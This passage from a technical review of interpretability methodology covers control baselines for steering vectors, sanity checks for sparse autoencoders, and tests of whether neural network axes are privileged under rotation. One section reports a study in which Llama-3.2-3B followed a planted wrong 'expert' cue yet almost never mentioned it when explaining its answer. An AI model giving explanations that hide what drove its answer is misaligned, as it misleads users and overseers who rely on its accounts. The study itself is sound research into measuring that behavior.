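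| Procedure-matched | Scramble the labels and repeat the whole fitting procedure | Any direction this procedure extracts from these data has the effect |

*SteerCheck* (2026), a paper on auditing steering experiments, compares versions of all of these. As a stand-in for covariance matching, it draws random directions from the span of the top eight principal components. Its procedure-matched control takes the activation differences between paired prompts, flips the sign of each at random, and averages them. The experimenters named this control in advance as the strongest, but it can still resemble the real direction.

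In the extreme case where every pair has the same difference d, averaging after the random flips gives d multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. Unless that number is zero, rescaling the result to the original length gives d or −d. The differences in real pairs vary, so the control overlaps less with the original direction, but the overlap grows as the differences become more consistent. A control like this can reproduce an effect because it still contains the direction under test. *SteerCheck* therefore measures the overlap, but cautions that overlap alone doesn't prove the randomization invalid.

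Experimenters can also match groups of features instead of single directions. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to change a model's answer about a state capital to Austin. They suppressed the features they had labeled as belonging to the original state and amplified those labeled as Texas. This worked for 40 of 49 states. Using the same number of random features in each layer worked for none, but few random features would have anything to do with Austin. Birardi and Paulo therefore also tried the features with the most influence on the output, ignoring their labels. Even with about 100 features per intervention, this control worked for only 6 states, which is better evidence that the labels matter.

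### A better baseline in GPT-2

Earlier work on GPT-2 found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, which is never perfect, changed the model's predictions far more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Researchers called the SAE's errors "pathological" because they seemed to damage something the model particularly depended on.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with a better baseline, using the difference between two random activations generated with the covariance of real ones as the direction. In layer 6, where they ran most of their experiments, moving along these directions changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same length did, though the match was looser in some other layers. Most of the apparent pathology came from comparing the errors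 with directions in which activations rarely vary.

The choice of baseline also affected a result that might suggest SAEs find directions the model uses. For every SAE tested, pushing along its dictionary directions had more effect than pushing along isotropic ones. Whether pushing along the dictionary directions also had more effect than the covariance-matched baseline depended on the type of SAE and on how many entries the SAE used per activation.

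A baseline can be too strong as well. Heimersheim had previously worked with a version that moved from the original activation x toward a random target t. After a fraction a of the journey, the activation is

(1 − a)x + at.

Moving an activation x toward a target adds some of the target and removes part of x. Lee and Heimersheim found that this changed the output more than moving in a direction that leaves x out, whether the targets were real or randomly generated. Real targets had seemed to matter more than random ones in the earlier work, but this difference almost disappeared once x was left out of the direction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the model is more sensitive to movement toward activations it generates itself than to movement in random directions. Such a comparison needs the same correction before it can support any conclusion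 about the target.

### Directions fitted to scrambled labels

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether a language model, when explaining its answer, uses the information that led to it. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In Llama-3.2-3B, this cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 63.8 percentage points. When asked to explain the choice, the model mentioned the cue in only 0.43 percent of cases.

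Eftekharizadeh compared activations from prompts that differed only in which option the cue named, and fitted a direction for each switch from one option to another. The fitted model predicted held-out differences with an R² of about 0.95, so the activations contained the cue. To test whether the explanation depended on it, Eftekharizadeh erased the direction at the last token before the answer and measured the next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation. A score of 1 means that the probabilities moved as far as they would have if the cue had named the other option.

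The effect was tiny, at 0.0028 (confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), but it was larger than the effect of a covariance-matched random direction, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in all three seeds. For the stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels separately for each training question and repeated the fit, which produced directions that reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that the upper confidence limit of this share be below 50 percent, so the claim failed.

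An isotropic control would probably have passed, because its direction would have been nearly orthogonal to the cue direction and would have removed very little of the activation. Even the covariance-matched direction, which removed about 1.9 times as much as the cue direction, had a smaller effect than the cue direction did. The scrambled directions were a harder test because they were built from the changes that occur when the cue names a different option. They removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much of the activation as the cue direction, so larger edits don't explain the result.

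The control may be too strict, for the same reason as the sign-flipped differences in *SteerCheck*. The differences between prompts consist almost entirely of information about which option the cue named (R² = 0.95), so combining them under the wrong labels should still give a direction that carries this information, although it no longer corresponds to the right pair of options. Seven options differ along at most six dimensions, where two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.41, compared with 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The experiment is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to one pair of options, but weaker evidence that the explanation ignores the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the explanation's use of the cue is "not established".

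The study's one positive result has a different matching problem, because the edits differed in size. In Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along the cue direction with its value under the other cue. The effect, 0.00047, exceeded both controls in all three seeds and met the criterion set in advance. But the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the edit along the covariance-matched one. The procedure makes this imbalance almost inevitable because it fits the direction to the change between cues, so switching cues moves the activation further along that direction than along most others. All the directions had length 1, but that doesn't make the edits equally large.

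The study also transplanted whole activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194, while activations from a run with a different cue changed them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of the cue, so the 0.194 change is little evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

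### SAEs with frozen random parts

An SAE has an encoder, which determines which dictionary entries are active for a given activation, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each entry adds to the reconstruction. Heap and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on random networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained network, randomized part of the SAE, and trained the rest as usual on 500 million tokens.

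One baseline freezes the decoder at random directions and another freezes the encoder's weights. A "soft-frozen" decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows the results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its dictionary has 73,728 entries, about 160 of which are active at a time.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
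|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Sparse probing measures how accurately the best single entry predicts a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Causal editing tests whether changing entries can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

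The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. It concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing but only 0.66 on sparse probing.

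The current version also reports significance tests over two SAE designs and three network layers. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. One of the baselines they beat had evidently failed to train, since it explained no variance and scored exactly 0.500 on sparse probing. With only three training seeds per SAE, the tests could easily have missed real differences, so the non-significant comparisons don't establish that the SAEs are equal. The current version still says that the baselines match, but it concludes more narrowly that good benchmark scores aren't sufficient evidence of meaningful features and that the findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

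The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, partly because each baseline leaves a lot of room for learning. A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it allows

new direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × learned direction,

where the two parts are orthogonal and have length 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen entry has almost no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of an arbitrary true feature. That is correct, but every entry can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with one. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. With a completely frozen decoder and the same kind of random start, it was 0.562. Learned directions do seem to help with editing.

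The interpretability score needs a different baseline. Like Heap and colleagues' explanation score, it depends on which texts activate an entry, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder affects the score only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learns, so the soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.88 is not very surprising. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of entries scored above 0.7.

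Sparse probing is easier for a frozen encoder because the researcher picks the best entry. Random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5, but the best of 73,728 will be about 4.3 standard deviations above that average. With the standard deviation of 0.018 from the earlier example, the best AUROC would be about 0.58. A property that accounts for more of the variance would give a higher score. Korznikov and colleagues also warn that the size of a dictionary can inflate this metric.

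Matching the covariance doesn't always make a random baseline stronger. It raised the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570, but lowered the frozen encoder's from 0.475 to 0.112. The paper uses the better choice for each baseline.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and checked whether SAEs could recover those directions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, three of four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, mostly the common ones. This is more direct evidence than the frozen baselines that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features. However, the fourth design did better, and the artificial data lack the correlations between features found in real networks.

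### Detecting fine-tuning with a random dictionary

A random dictionary can also show which part of a finding depends on learned features. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, studied how supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, changes Qwen3-1.7B. They applied SAEs to two layers and recorded which pairs of entries, one from each layer, tended to be active together. For each version of the model, they kept the 10,000 most strongly linked pairs. They then measured the overlap between two versions as the number of pairs they share divided by the number found in either.

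Training the same model twice also changes some links, so the change from fine-tuning has to exceed that variation. The random-dictionary test used six runs of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, as its reference. With the trained SAEs, the average overlap was 0.9626 between GRPO runs and 0.937 between the original and fine-tuned models, so z, the number of standard deviations from the GRPO average, was −15.9. Chen and colleagues then replaced the SAE's encoder with 32,768 random directions and kept about 50 active at a time, as in the trained SAE. The average overlap between GRPO runs fell to 0.8802, and the overlap between the original and fine-tuned models fell to 0.840 (z = −16.4).

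Random directions detect the change just as well as the trained dictionary does, so the large z isn't evidence that the SAE found meaningful features or that fine-tuning acted on them. This result is plausible because tens of thousands of random projections preserve much of the geometry of the activations. But it wasn't guaranteed, because the random dictionary could have added enough variation between runs to hide the change.

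The claim that fine-tuning shifts the activations still stands. The change from the original model to a GRPO model had a z of about 0 with random directions and −0.5 with the trained SAE, so the random dictionary doesn't flag every kind of training. Naming the features involved still requires the trained dictionary. For example, Chen and colleagues report that most of the links lost in fine-tuning led to one entry that responds to numbers, whitespace and markup. Neither dictionary shows that the model computes its answers differently, and neither do Chen and colleagues' separate causal tests.

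The test used only one random dictionary, and its reference runs came from a different training method. Chen and colleagues also found that building the links on a different type of GPU could change the overlap by about as much as repeating the training. They rebuilt the trained-dictionary results on one type of GPU, but not the random-dictionary results. Comparing SFT with repeated SFT runs in the rebuilt results gave z = −17.8. Because the comparisons share runs, they treat all these z values as descriptions of size rather than as probabilities. However large the z, if the original model were one more run of the same recipe, there would be a chance of up to 1/5 that it differed from all four repeated runs more than any two of them differed from each other.

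## Comparing native axes with rotated axes

To test whether a network's units are special as a set, a researcher has to replace all the axes at once, as a random rotation does. Comparing one direction with random ones is not enough. Rotation is a real test when the measurement depends on the axes, but it is a vacuous control for an L2 probe, whose result doesn't depend on them.

### What the test requires

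The researcher chooses a statistic that can change under rotation and computes it on the native axes, then again after each of many random rotations. If the native axes are arbitrary, they amount to one more random rotation, so the p-value formula for shuffled labels also applies.

Kurtosis is one suitable statistic, and it is high when a few large values dominate a set of numbers. A simple version divides the average fourth power by the square of the average square. For the four-unit activation (8, 0, 0, 0), the average fourth power is 1,024 and the average square is 16, so the kurtosis is 1,024/256 = 4. A rotation can turn this activation into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but a kurtosis of 256/256 = 1. The average kurtosis over random rotations of an activation with d units is 3d/(d + 2), which is 2 for four units and just under 3 for 4,096.

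The length of the activation would be useless as a statistic here, because every rotation preserves it. Kurtosis stays the same when the units change places, which is an advantage because initialization sets their order arbitrarily. A good statistic should ignore that order and respond only when the units mix.

A single unit can produce a high kurtosis. Suppose 4,095 units have ordinary values with a standard deviation of 1, and one more unit has a value of 60. The kurtosis is about 900, and a random rotation reduces it to about 3. A researcher can correctly reject the idea that the axes are arbitrary, but the other 4,095 units could still be random mixtures of whatever the network represents.

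### Three claims about special axes

Kurtosis therefore supports only the weak claim that the native axes have unusual statistics. Researchers often want to show that independently trained networks end up with the same axes, or that the axes correspond to concepts people would recognize, and each of these claims needs its own statistic.

| Claim | Statistic to compute before and after rotation | What it leaves open |
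|---|---|---|
| The axes have unusual statistics | Kurtosis of the activations | Whether other networks share the axes, and what they mean |
| The axes recur across networks | Correlation between the best-matching units of two networks | Whether the shared axes mean anything to people |
| The axes match human concepts | Correlation between a concept and the best single unit | Whether other networks devote a unit to the same concept |

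### Twelve language models

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested recurrence and concept matching in the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. Most were transformers, but three were versions of Mamba, a different architecture.

The experiment compared two models by running both on the same 627 sentences and averaging each unit's activation over the tokens of a sentence. Each unit in the target model was matched to the single axis in the source model that correlated with it most strongly, ignoring the sign, on a training set of sentences. The score was the correlation of each matched pair on held-out sentences, averaged over all target units. The procedure was repeated for 10 random rotations of the source model. Finally, gradient descent was used to search for the rotation with the highest score.

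The reference model was Pythia-160M, and one of its 12 partners was a copy trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones. The difference was 0.021, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027, and the correlation was higher with native axes in all 12 pairs.

The other targets did not come from language models. Some were measurements of activity in small volumes of the brain's language regions, recorded with fMRI while people read the same sentences in two experiments. The rest were linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is.

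| Target | Native minus rotated | Native higher in |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences, 12 types of contrast | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
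| Ratings of words on six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Ratings of words for emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The correlations with brain activity were low in absolute terms, but the recordings are noisy, so no model could have predicted them closely. The correlations fell by about 17 percent in one experiment (from 0.065 to 0.054) and 27 percent in the other (from 0.071 to 0.052).

The results also hold across layers. The average difference was positive in all 32 combinations of four depths and eight targets, and statistically significant in 28.

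For the 12 pairs of models, the p-value is about 0.0005, the smallest the test can produce with 12 pairs. If each side is equally likely to win, 12 wins out of 12 have a two-sided probability of 2/4,096. However, the pairs aren't independent, because every pair includes Pythia-160M and four of the models are different sizes of GPT-2. Counting each of the six families once would raise the smallest possible p-value to 2/64, or about 0.03.

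De Varda and colleagues also left out a few extreme values that inflated the results. The first token of a sentence, and often the final punctuation mark, had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

A native advantage between two models doesn't quite prove that they have the same axes. Each comparison rotates one model and leaves the other in its native units. If the rotated model's units have very unequal variances, for example, rotation can change how well its axes match even an arbitrary fixed set of targets. Swapping the models' roles and averaging, as de Varda and colleagues did, doesn't remove this possibility. Rotating both models would help, because if they do have the same axes, the native advantage should shrink once the other model's axes are random.

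### Sparser readouts and growth during training

Rotation changes a ridge probe's individual weights but not its accuracy, so in the same study de Varda and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the weights. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on a few units in the native basis than after random rotations.

De Varda and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model itself can read a feature from a few units. They fitted the probe themselves, so the result shows that such a readout is available but not that later layers use it. They also suggest that sparse readouts reduce interference between features, but acknowledge that they didn't test this.

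Checkpoints from before training provide a useful negative control, because two randomly initialized networks have had no opportunity to learn the same axes. A sound test should therefore find little or no native advantage. For each of five sizes of Pythia, the researchers compared two models that differed in random seed and data order. Before training, the native advantage averaged 0.003, with a confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.007. By the end of training, the average had grown to 0.014 (0.010 to 0.018), and the advantage had increased in all five sizes. Much of the growth came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps.

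The control with untrained networks could have failed. If the matching procedure favored native axes for some technical reason, they would probably have had a clear advantage in those networks too. The result also indicates that training produces most of the effect, though the architecture may contribute a little.

### How much a small, consistent effect can support

The native axes fell well short of the best rotation that gradient descent found, which beat them for all 12 models on every target. The search started from the native basis and kept whichever rotation scored best on validation data, so a better score was nearly guaranteed and only the size of the gap is informative.

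For the brain data, the gap is moderate. In the larger experiment, with all language-responsive volumes included, the scores were 0.037 for random rotations, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The score for native axes is therefore about a third of the way from random to best, and the proportion is the same in the other experiment.

The gap was larger for the linguistic features. The best rotation reached a correlation of 0.78 for grammatical contrasts and about 0.6 for word ratings. These values are close to what a linear probe could achieve, because a rotation can point one axis along the direction a probe would use. One rotation could work for all the features at once with almost no loss, since there were only 23 targets and each model has hundreds of axes. The gap shows that information about these features is mostly spread over many units.

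An average advantage of 0.021 could arise because every unit matches slightly better than a random axis would, or because one unit in 20 gains 0.42 while the rest gain nothing. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, though the difference would matter a great deal to a researcher interested in particular units.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that the axes of a language model's residual stream are not entirely arbitrary, but it offers little support for interpreting a typical unit on its own. Based on squared correlations, a matched native axis accounts for about 7 percent of a target unit's variance, while a random axis accounts for about 6 percent.

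### Image classifiers with and without a ReLU

Experiments on image classifiers show that rotation can raise, lower or preserve a score, depending on the network. *Network Dissection* (Bau et al., 2017) introduced a method that compares where a unit is active in an image with where people have marked a concept, such as "dog" or "sky", and counts the unit as interpretable if the two match well enough. In one layer of the image classifier AlexNet, the number of interpretable units fell as the researchers rotated the axes further from the native ones.

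*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the result of this comparison depends on the layer's nonlinear function. Without such a function, the next layer can undo any rotation, so the individual units need not mean anything, as *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also notes.

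A ReLU removes this freedom. It turns both (1, −1) and (1, −3) into (1, 0). If the network rotates the two vectors by 45 degrees first, the ReLU outputs about (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 0). No later step could turn the single vector (1, 0) into these two different vectors, so the network can't make up for the early rotation. Godfrey and colleagues proved that the next layer can undo an invertible linear change made before a ReLU only if the change reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both.

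They then tested the prediction on three networks. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each block, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 trained without that final ReLU, the number stayed about the same. The number rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a nonlinear function at that point.

The networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, which left less room for a decline. But the count rose in ConvNeXt after rotation, so a low starting count doesn't determine the result. Since rotation doesn't always make units look less interpretable, a fall in another network is evidence that its native axes are special.

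Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, provides a positive control by choosing the special axes in advance. Bird built small networks that compress and reconstruct images of digits. In one, the layer of interest had 24 units, but the nonlinear function acted along 48 other directions. Bird then swept a narrow cone through the layer's activation space and counted the activations inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the 48 chosen directions rather than the native units, a pattern that was absent before training.

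Together, these experiments are good evidence that a nonlinear function can cause special axes. It can't be the only cause, because de Varda and colleagues found special axes in residual streams, where no function acts on each unit separately. They suggest the Adam optimizer as another possible cause.

### Axes that recur across vision networks

A known weakness of scores based on single best matches, like the one in the language-model study, is that they can make a wide network look similar to almost any other network. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example with two networks, X and Y, whose units are completely uncorrelated, and a wider network Z that contains copies of the units of both. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, so both networks get a perfect score with Z even though they have nothing in common with each other.

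Their alternative gives each of a network's N units a weight of 1/N and requires all of the weight in both networks to be matched. A unit can split its weight among several partners. The score is the highest weighted average correlation that any such matching can achieve. In the example, X and Y now each score 0.5 with Z, because half of Z has no counterpart in them. The weakness matters less when comparing native with rotated axes, since rotation doesn't change the number of units.

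Khosla and Williams trained pairs of image classifiers that differed in random seed, architecture or dataset, and gradually rotated the axes of one classifier's representation in each pair. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased for all three kinds of pair, in both early and late layers. Methods such as linear CKA would have given the same score at every rotation.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the approach to brain recordings. They report that axes are consistent across individuals, across artificial networks with different designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same type of input. A full paper followed in 2026. According to de Varda and colleagues, native axes come much closer to the best rotation in those sensory systems than in language models.

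Godfrey and colleagues tested more directly whether image classifiers share the same axes, apart from their order. They connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through an extra layer and measured the loss in accuracy. Accuracy hardly fell when the extra layer could apply any linear map. When it could only reorder and rescale channels (the equivalent of units in these networks), the loss was still below about 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tested. Much, but not all, of the difference between the networks is therefore in the order and scale of their channels.

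### Do transformers differ by a random rotation?

The conclusion of *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to contradict de Varda and colleagues. McCann studied nine Pythia-70m language models trained from different random seeds. At seven points in the network, McCann compared one model with each of the others and fitted the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other. McCann concludes that these rotations are indistinguishable from rotations drawn uniformly at random. If so, the models share a geometry but none of their individual axes.

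Part of the evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which leaves every axis where it is. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries, and for d units it equals

√(2d − 2 tr R),

where tr R is the sum of the entries on R's diagonal. In a random rotation, tr R averages 0, so the distance should be about √(2d). The models have 512 units, which gives 32.00. McCann measured an average of 31.99.

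If two models had exactly the same axes but numbered in a different order, R would contain a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Its diagonal entries would add up to the number of units with the same index in both models. If no units shared an index, the distance would be exactly 32.00. A random reordering leaves one unit in place on average, which gives about 31.97. The measured distance therefore can't distinguish identical axes in a new order from a random rotation.

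The result is nearly guaranteed for any pair of independently trained models. Initialization treats all units alike, so every numbering of them is equally likely. The average of tr R over all numberings of one model's units is the sum of the entries of R divided by 512, which lies between −1 and 1 for any rotation. The expected squared distance is therefore between 1,022 and 1,026, which corresponds to a distance between 31.97 and 32.03. This holds whether the models share all their axes or none, so the measurement is a forced null.

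The distance is more informative when two networks number their axes the same way. McCann also compared an early and a final checkpoint from one training run of the same model. The distance was 16.81, which implies an average diagonal entry of about 0.72. Each diagonal entry is the cosine between an axis and its earlier counterpart, and the average would be near 0 for a random rotation.

### What the eigenvalue test can separate

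A structured rotation could be as far from the identity as a random one, so McCann also tested R's eigenvalues. A rotation turns different planes of the space by different angles, and its eigenvalues give those angles. The eigenvalues of a large random rotation are spread almost evenly around the unit circle. McCann compared the fitted rotations with random ones using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.0027 for all the rotations combined and between 0.0068 and 0.0104 for individual ones, with p-values of about 1.

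However, a reordering usually has evenly spread angles too. Any reordering consists of cycles, in which unit A takes the place of B, B takes the place of C, and so on until the last unit takes the place of A. A cycle of k units has the angles

0, 360/k, 2 × 360/k, …, (k − 1) × 360/k degrees,

which are perfectly evenly spaced. If all 512 units form one cycle, the gap between their angles and an even spread is at most 1/512, or about 0.002.

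A random reordering of 512 units has about seven cycles on average. Each cycle can add at most 1/512 to the gap, so the gap is typically no more than about 0.013. For 512 eigenvalues, the test rejects at the 0.05 level only when the gap exceeds about 0.06. That would require more than 30 cycles, which a random reordering would almost never have.

The test can detect some special reorderings. If the units swapped places in 256 pairs, all the angles would be 0 or 180 degrees and the test would reject easily. But two models with randomly numbered units have practically no chance of differing in this way. The kind of reordering that might relate them would give a high p-value, just as a random rotation does.

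The p-values near 1 aren't strong evidence of randomness either. The test assumes independent observations, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation are much more evenly spaced than independent points would be. McCann tested each rotation separately to address this, but eigenvalues within a single rotation still depend on one another.

### Evidence from sparse autoencoders and the nearest reordering

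McCann also trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one model and applied them to the others. At most points in the network, the reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. After McCann rotated the activations with R, the SAEs explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance. The same pattern would appear if the models differed only in the order of their units. An SAE depends on that order, so it would fail on the reordered units, and the fitting procedure would repair the failure because it searches over all rotations, including reorderings.

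The recovery is also weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In a smaller transformer that McCann trained to track nested brackets, SAEs explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the same features in them. In the Pythia models, McCann compared when each SAE entry was active in one model and in another. Rotation raised the average correlations from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. A single rotation therefore accounts for some of the difference between the models but leaves much of it unexplained.

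Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each model, the best-matching dictionary directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers, without any rotation. If the models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.16. The SAEs may have started from the same random dictionary and changed little during training. In that case, the high cosine reflects how McCann trained the SAEs and isn't evidence about the models.

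One of McCann's measurements, the distance from each fitted R to the closest reordering, does distinguish a rotation from a reordering. The distance averaged 29.6, and it would be 0 if the models had the same axes in a different order. McCann is therefore right that mapping one model onto the other requires mixing the units.

This measurement is less decisive about whether the axes have a slight tendency to recur. A distance of 29.6 means the entries of R at the matched positions average about 0.144, compared with 1 for a perfect match. In a random rotation of this size, the largest of the 512 entries in a row averages about 0.134, so the average for even the best reordering should be lower than that. If the search could also flip signs, the limit would be about 0.143 and the measured value would be unsurprising. Otherwise, the fitted rotations were slightly closer to a reordering than chance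 allows.

This search could also miss a small shared component. If each axis had a true counterpart with a cosine of 0.05, the search would usually pick an accidental match instead, because those reach about 0.13. De Varda and colleagues have a better chance of detecting such a component, because they match units on one set of sentences, score them on another, and run the same search on randomly rotated axes.

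## Rotating or retraining the network itself

Measuring activations can show that a network's native axes are unusual, but not why. To find the cause, researchers change the network's weights or train it differently, then measure again. Some of these changes can only give one result, because one can rotate a network internally without changing what it computes.

### Rotations that cancel out

Take two layers with no nonlinear function between them. The first multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁, and the second multiplies the result by W₂. If we rotate the first layer's output by R and multiply the second layer's weights by Rᵀ, then

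(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

This is the algebra of the retrained probe, with the next layer in the probe's place.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the same argument for a whole transformer. Before a block reads the residual stream h, a normalization step N divides h by the root mean square of its units. A rotation preserves length, so N(Rh) = RN(h). Now multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by R, and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ. Each reader W then computes

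WRᵀN(Rh) = WRᵀRN(h) = WN(h),

so every block receives what it received before and the network's output is identical. *ARO* (2026) adds that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same R.

The unchanged output is a forced match, because it would occur in a trained or random network, whether or not single units meant anything. Language models often have a few units with enormous values, which make it hard to store activations in 4 bits. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the models so that these outliers disappear while the output stays the same. We therefore can't infer from a model's behavior whether it had unusual axes.

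### What stops a rotation from cancelling

Most normalization layers also multiply each unit by a learned number called its gain. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1 and the normalized activation is (1, 0). Applying the gains and then rotating by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 1.41). Rotating first and then applying the gains gives about (1.41, 0.71), so the next layer would receive a different vector.

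This obstacle usually depends only on how the network stores its weights. One can remove the gains from the normalization by multiplying them into the matrix applied to the normalized activation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that neighboring weights can also absorb the mean subtraction in LayerNorm, another common normalization. After either change, any rotation cancels out again. But some designs normalize a block's output before adding it to the residual stream. In these designs, no later matrix acts on that output alone, so the gains can't be merged into one and the rotation changes the function.

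Far fewer rotations are harmless if nobody merges the gains. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that when no two units have the same gains in every layer, only reordering the units and flipping their signs preserves the function. Sweeney found no two units with the same gains in every layer in five public language models. Random permitted changes altered the outputs of seven models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping the signs of individual units is not permitted in GPT-2, because its LayerNorm subtracts the mean, and doing so altered the output by 105.8. The permitted changes test whether the code applies the transformations correctly, and the GPT-2 sign flips are a positive control for that test.

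Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, calls a rotation inserted between layers "functionally vacuous" unless it acts on a part of the network that cannot absorb it. Oskin's examples are gains and a frozen output matrix that shares its weights with the embeddings. The embeddings come before the rotation and the output matrix comes after it, so canceling the rotation would require changing one without the other, which the shared weights prevent.

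Rotating part of a network without compensating for it elsewhere is an ordinary intervention whose result isn't determined in advance. Oskin trained 12-layer language models with 125 million parameters and rotated the vectors that attention copies between tokens toward the directions the output matrix reads. At 10 degrees, this increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated vector instead of mixing it with others, the ratio fell to 1.05. The random rotation was a fair control because it was equally large and could have done as much damage. The comparison supports the claim that attention's mixing makes these particular directions harmful, at least for small rotations. At 40 degrees, the ratio fell from 64 to 16 because any rotation that large damages the model.

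Oskin also trained models with a fixed rotation already in place halfway through the network. Across 25 usable runs with 13 different rotations, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, ranged from 0.226 to 0.287. Usable models without a rotation scored between 0.254 and 0.271. Training could have failed with most rotations, so the result is evidence that these models don't need one particular set of axes. The evidence is weaker because the comparison excludes failed runs and only the rotated models had an extra training penalty.

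### Rotating a layer, freezing it and retraining the rest

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal tested whether later layers could learn to work with rotated axes. They started with a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92 percent accuracy. They rotated the first layer's values just before its nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network.

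Retraining didn't repair the damage. Accuracy fell considerably, and rotating more layers lowered it further. The drop in accuracy was similar to that in a network whose early layers had random, untrained weights. Both networks had the same number of layers left to train, so a shortage of trainable layers can't explain why the rotated network did as badly as the random one.

This was a real test because Brown and colleagues rotated the values before the nonlinear function. If they had rotated them afterward, the next layer could have undone the rotation exactly. Godfrey and colleagues' proof rules out an exact repair when the rotation comes first, but retraining could still have produced a different solution that worked as well. It didn't, which is good evidence that the axes matter in this network. This result doesn't show that single units represent recognizable concepts.

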